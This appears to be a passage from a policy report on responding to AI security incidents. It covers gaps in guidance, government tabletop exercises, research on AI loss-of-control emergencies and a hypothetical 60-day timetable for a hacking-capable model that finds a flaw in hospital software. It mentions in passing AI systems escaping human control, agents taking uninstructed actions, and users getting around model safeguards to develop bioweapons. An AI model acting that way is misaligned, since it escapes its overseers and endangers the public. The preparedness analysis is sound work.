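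The guidance has a larger gap in its coverage of harm after release. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed it to take. A criminal who tells a released model to attack a power company has given it an instruction, so the attack falls outside the definition. The general cyber plans would cover the power company's side of the incident, but neither they nor the guidance specifies what the developer of the misused model should do.

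### What exercises have tested

CISA ran the first US government exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 experts met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through their response to a scenario as it unfolds. SecurityWeek reported that the exercise concerned incidents that endangered an AI system, other systems it enabled or created, or information stored on them. Participants looked for better ways to share information and for weaknesses in their own plans. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises* lists OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA among the participants in one of CISA's exercises.

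A second exercise added critical infrastructure operators who were introducing AI. They tested a draft playbook for cooperation between government and industry, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It mostly covers voluntary information sharing, and it predates models that could take over a company network unaided.

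In 2025, RAND described an exercise called Robot Insurgency, whose scenario was closer to the dangers of 2026. Participants played senior White House advisers during a wave of destructive cyberattacks. They first had to work out whether a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI system acting on its own was responsible, because each would call for a different response. Hugging Face faced the same question a year later in a real but much milder incident.

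Other games test judgment more than procedure. The *IQT AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for American intelligence agencies, includes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run companies and governments that compete to build advanced AI. Such games can show leaders how rivalry distorts their decisions, but they will not show whether anyone answers a developer's emergency number.

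Researchers had identified many of the gaps before the incidents of 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examined how well the US government could handle three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a model's weights, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. RAND Europe's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani et al., 2025) focused on the first emergency and divided the response into detecting the problem, escalating it to people with authority, and containing it. OpenAI was slow to detect the problem in July, which delayed escalation and containment.

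Exercises are good at exposing faults in a plan. If two departments each think the other is in charge, an afternoon tabletop exercise will usually reveal it. A successful exercise is much weaker evidence that the plan works, because participants know that nobody will be hurt and the scenario's writers chose which problems would come up. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue in *Train as you fight* (2026) that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises as well as checklists and plans. Realism helps, but it is expensive, and an agency that can afford one elaborate exercise a year may learn more from a short, unannounced telephone test every month.

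Exercises are also of little use if nobody acts on the results. In 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the government had still not carried out many of the recommendations, and its plans were for a different disease. After an AI exercise, a government could also fail to act on the results or plan for the wrong threat, and the scenario will go out of date much faster.

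### A hypothetical timetable

In this hypothetical case, an American developer plans to release a model to the public on day 30. On day 0, the model scores above the threshold for hacking ability in a government test. During the test, it also finds a serious flaw in a program that hospitals use for remote access. The government's response plan, which is also invented, names the national cyber director as lead.

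| Day | Decision due | Who decides | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | who needs to know about the result and the flaw | national cyber director | CISA and the program's maker hear that day |
| 7 | whether the result is sound enough to act on | NSA, with CAISSI's written opinion | officials treat it as sound |
| 21 | which organisations get the model early, and whether the response plan works | developer and CISA | only makers of critical software get it |
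| 30 | whether to release the model to everyone, to partners or to nobody | developer, unless officials have a legal power | partners only, for 30 more days |
| 45 | how to respond to a serious attack | national cyber director | CISA warns hospitals and the developer freezes its records |

The default in the last column matters most, because officials who disagree or cannot reach one another tend to put decisions off. The default determines what happens if they have not decided.

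On day 1, the program's maker needs the details of the flaw, but hardly anyone needs to know which model found it. By day 7, a second team has repeated the test ten times and succeeded each time. Those results imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 74% on that task, which is ample reason to continue.

The maker publishes its fix on day 21. The same day, CISA calls everyone on the contact list without warning and finds that the developer's night number does not work. The developer has nine days to correct the number.

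By day 30, many hospitals have not installed the repair. If they follow the curve fitted to the 2025 patching data, starting from the repair on day 21, the share of machines still exposed is:

- 70% on day 30
- 40% on day 45
- 25% on day 60

A 30-day delay would therefore cut the number of exposed machines by almost two-thirds, which is a good reason to release the model only to partners at first. The developer in this example agrees to do so. If a developer refuses, officials can try an export letter like the one they sent in June, though no court has settled whether such a letter is legal.

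On day 45, two hospitals lose their networks within an hour. The attack came through the remote-access program, and its speed suggests an AI agent, but nobody knows which one. The plan takes effect after two similar attacks on hospitals in one day, so the director can act without proof that a model was involved. CISA tells other hospitals to install the patch or disconnect the program, and the FBI starts to investigate. The developer preserves its records and searches them for the technique used in the attack.

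If the search finds that someone was using one partner's account from an unfamiliar place, the developer can close that account within minutes without cutting off the other partners, some of whom are using the model to help the hospitals. If the search finds nothing, the attacker may have used another model, and switching this one off would mostly hurt defenders. A full shutdown makes sense if the records show many accounts misusing the model in ways its safeguards cannot stop.

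The first public statement can be short. It should tell hospitals what to do, admit that the cause is unknown and say when the next statement will come. Naming the model too early could be unfair to the developer and could prompt other attackers to look for ways to use it.

The director lifts the emergency measures after two weeks without new victims if CISA has confirmed that the hospitals it warned have repaired or disconnected the program. Public release is due on day 60 but cannot go ahead until the developer has changed how it checks partners' accounts and CAISSI has tested the change. If CAISSI has not finished testing by day 75, the restriction ends unless the director renews it in writing and gives reasons.

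British officials would have fewer choices in the same case. If AISI had access to the model, it could pass its findings to the NCSC on day 1, and the NCSC could publish advice alongside the repair on day 21. No minister could make the developer wait on day 30. If the hospitals attacked on day 45 were British, the records identifying the attacker would probably be on American servers, and getting them quickly would depend on a prior arrangement between the two governments and the developer.
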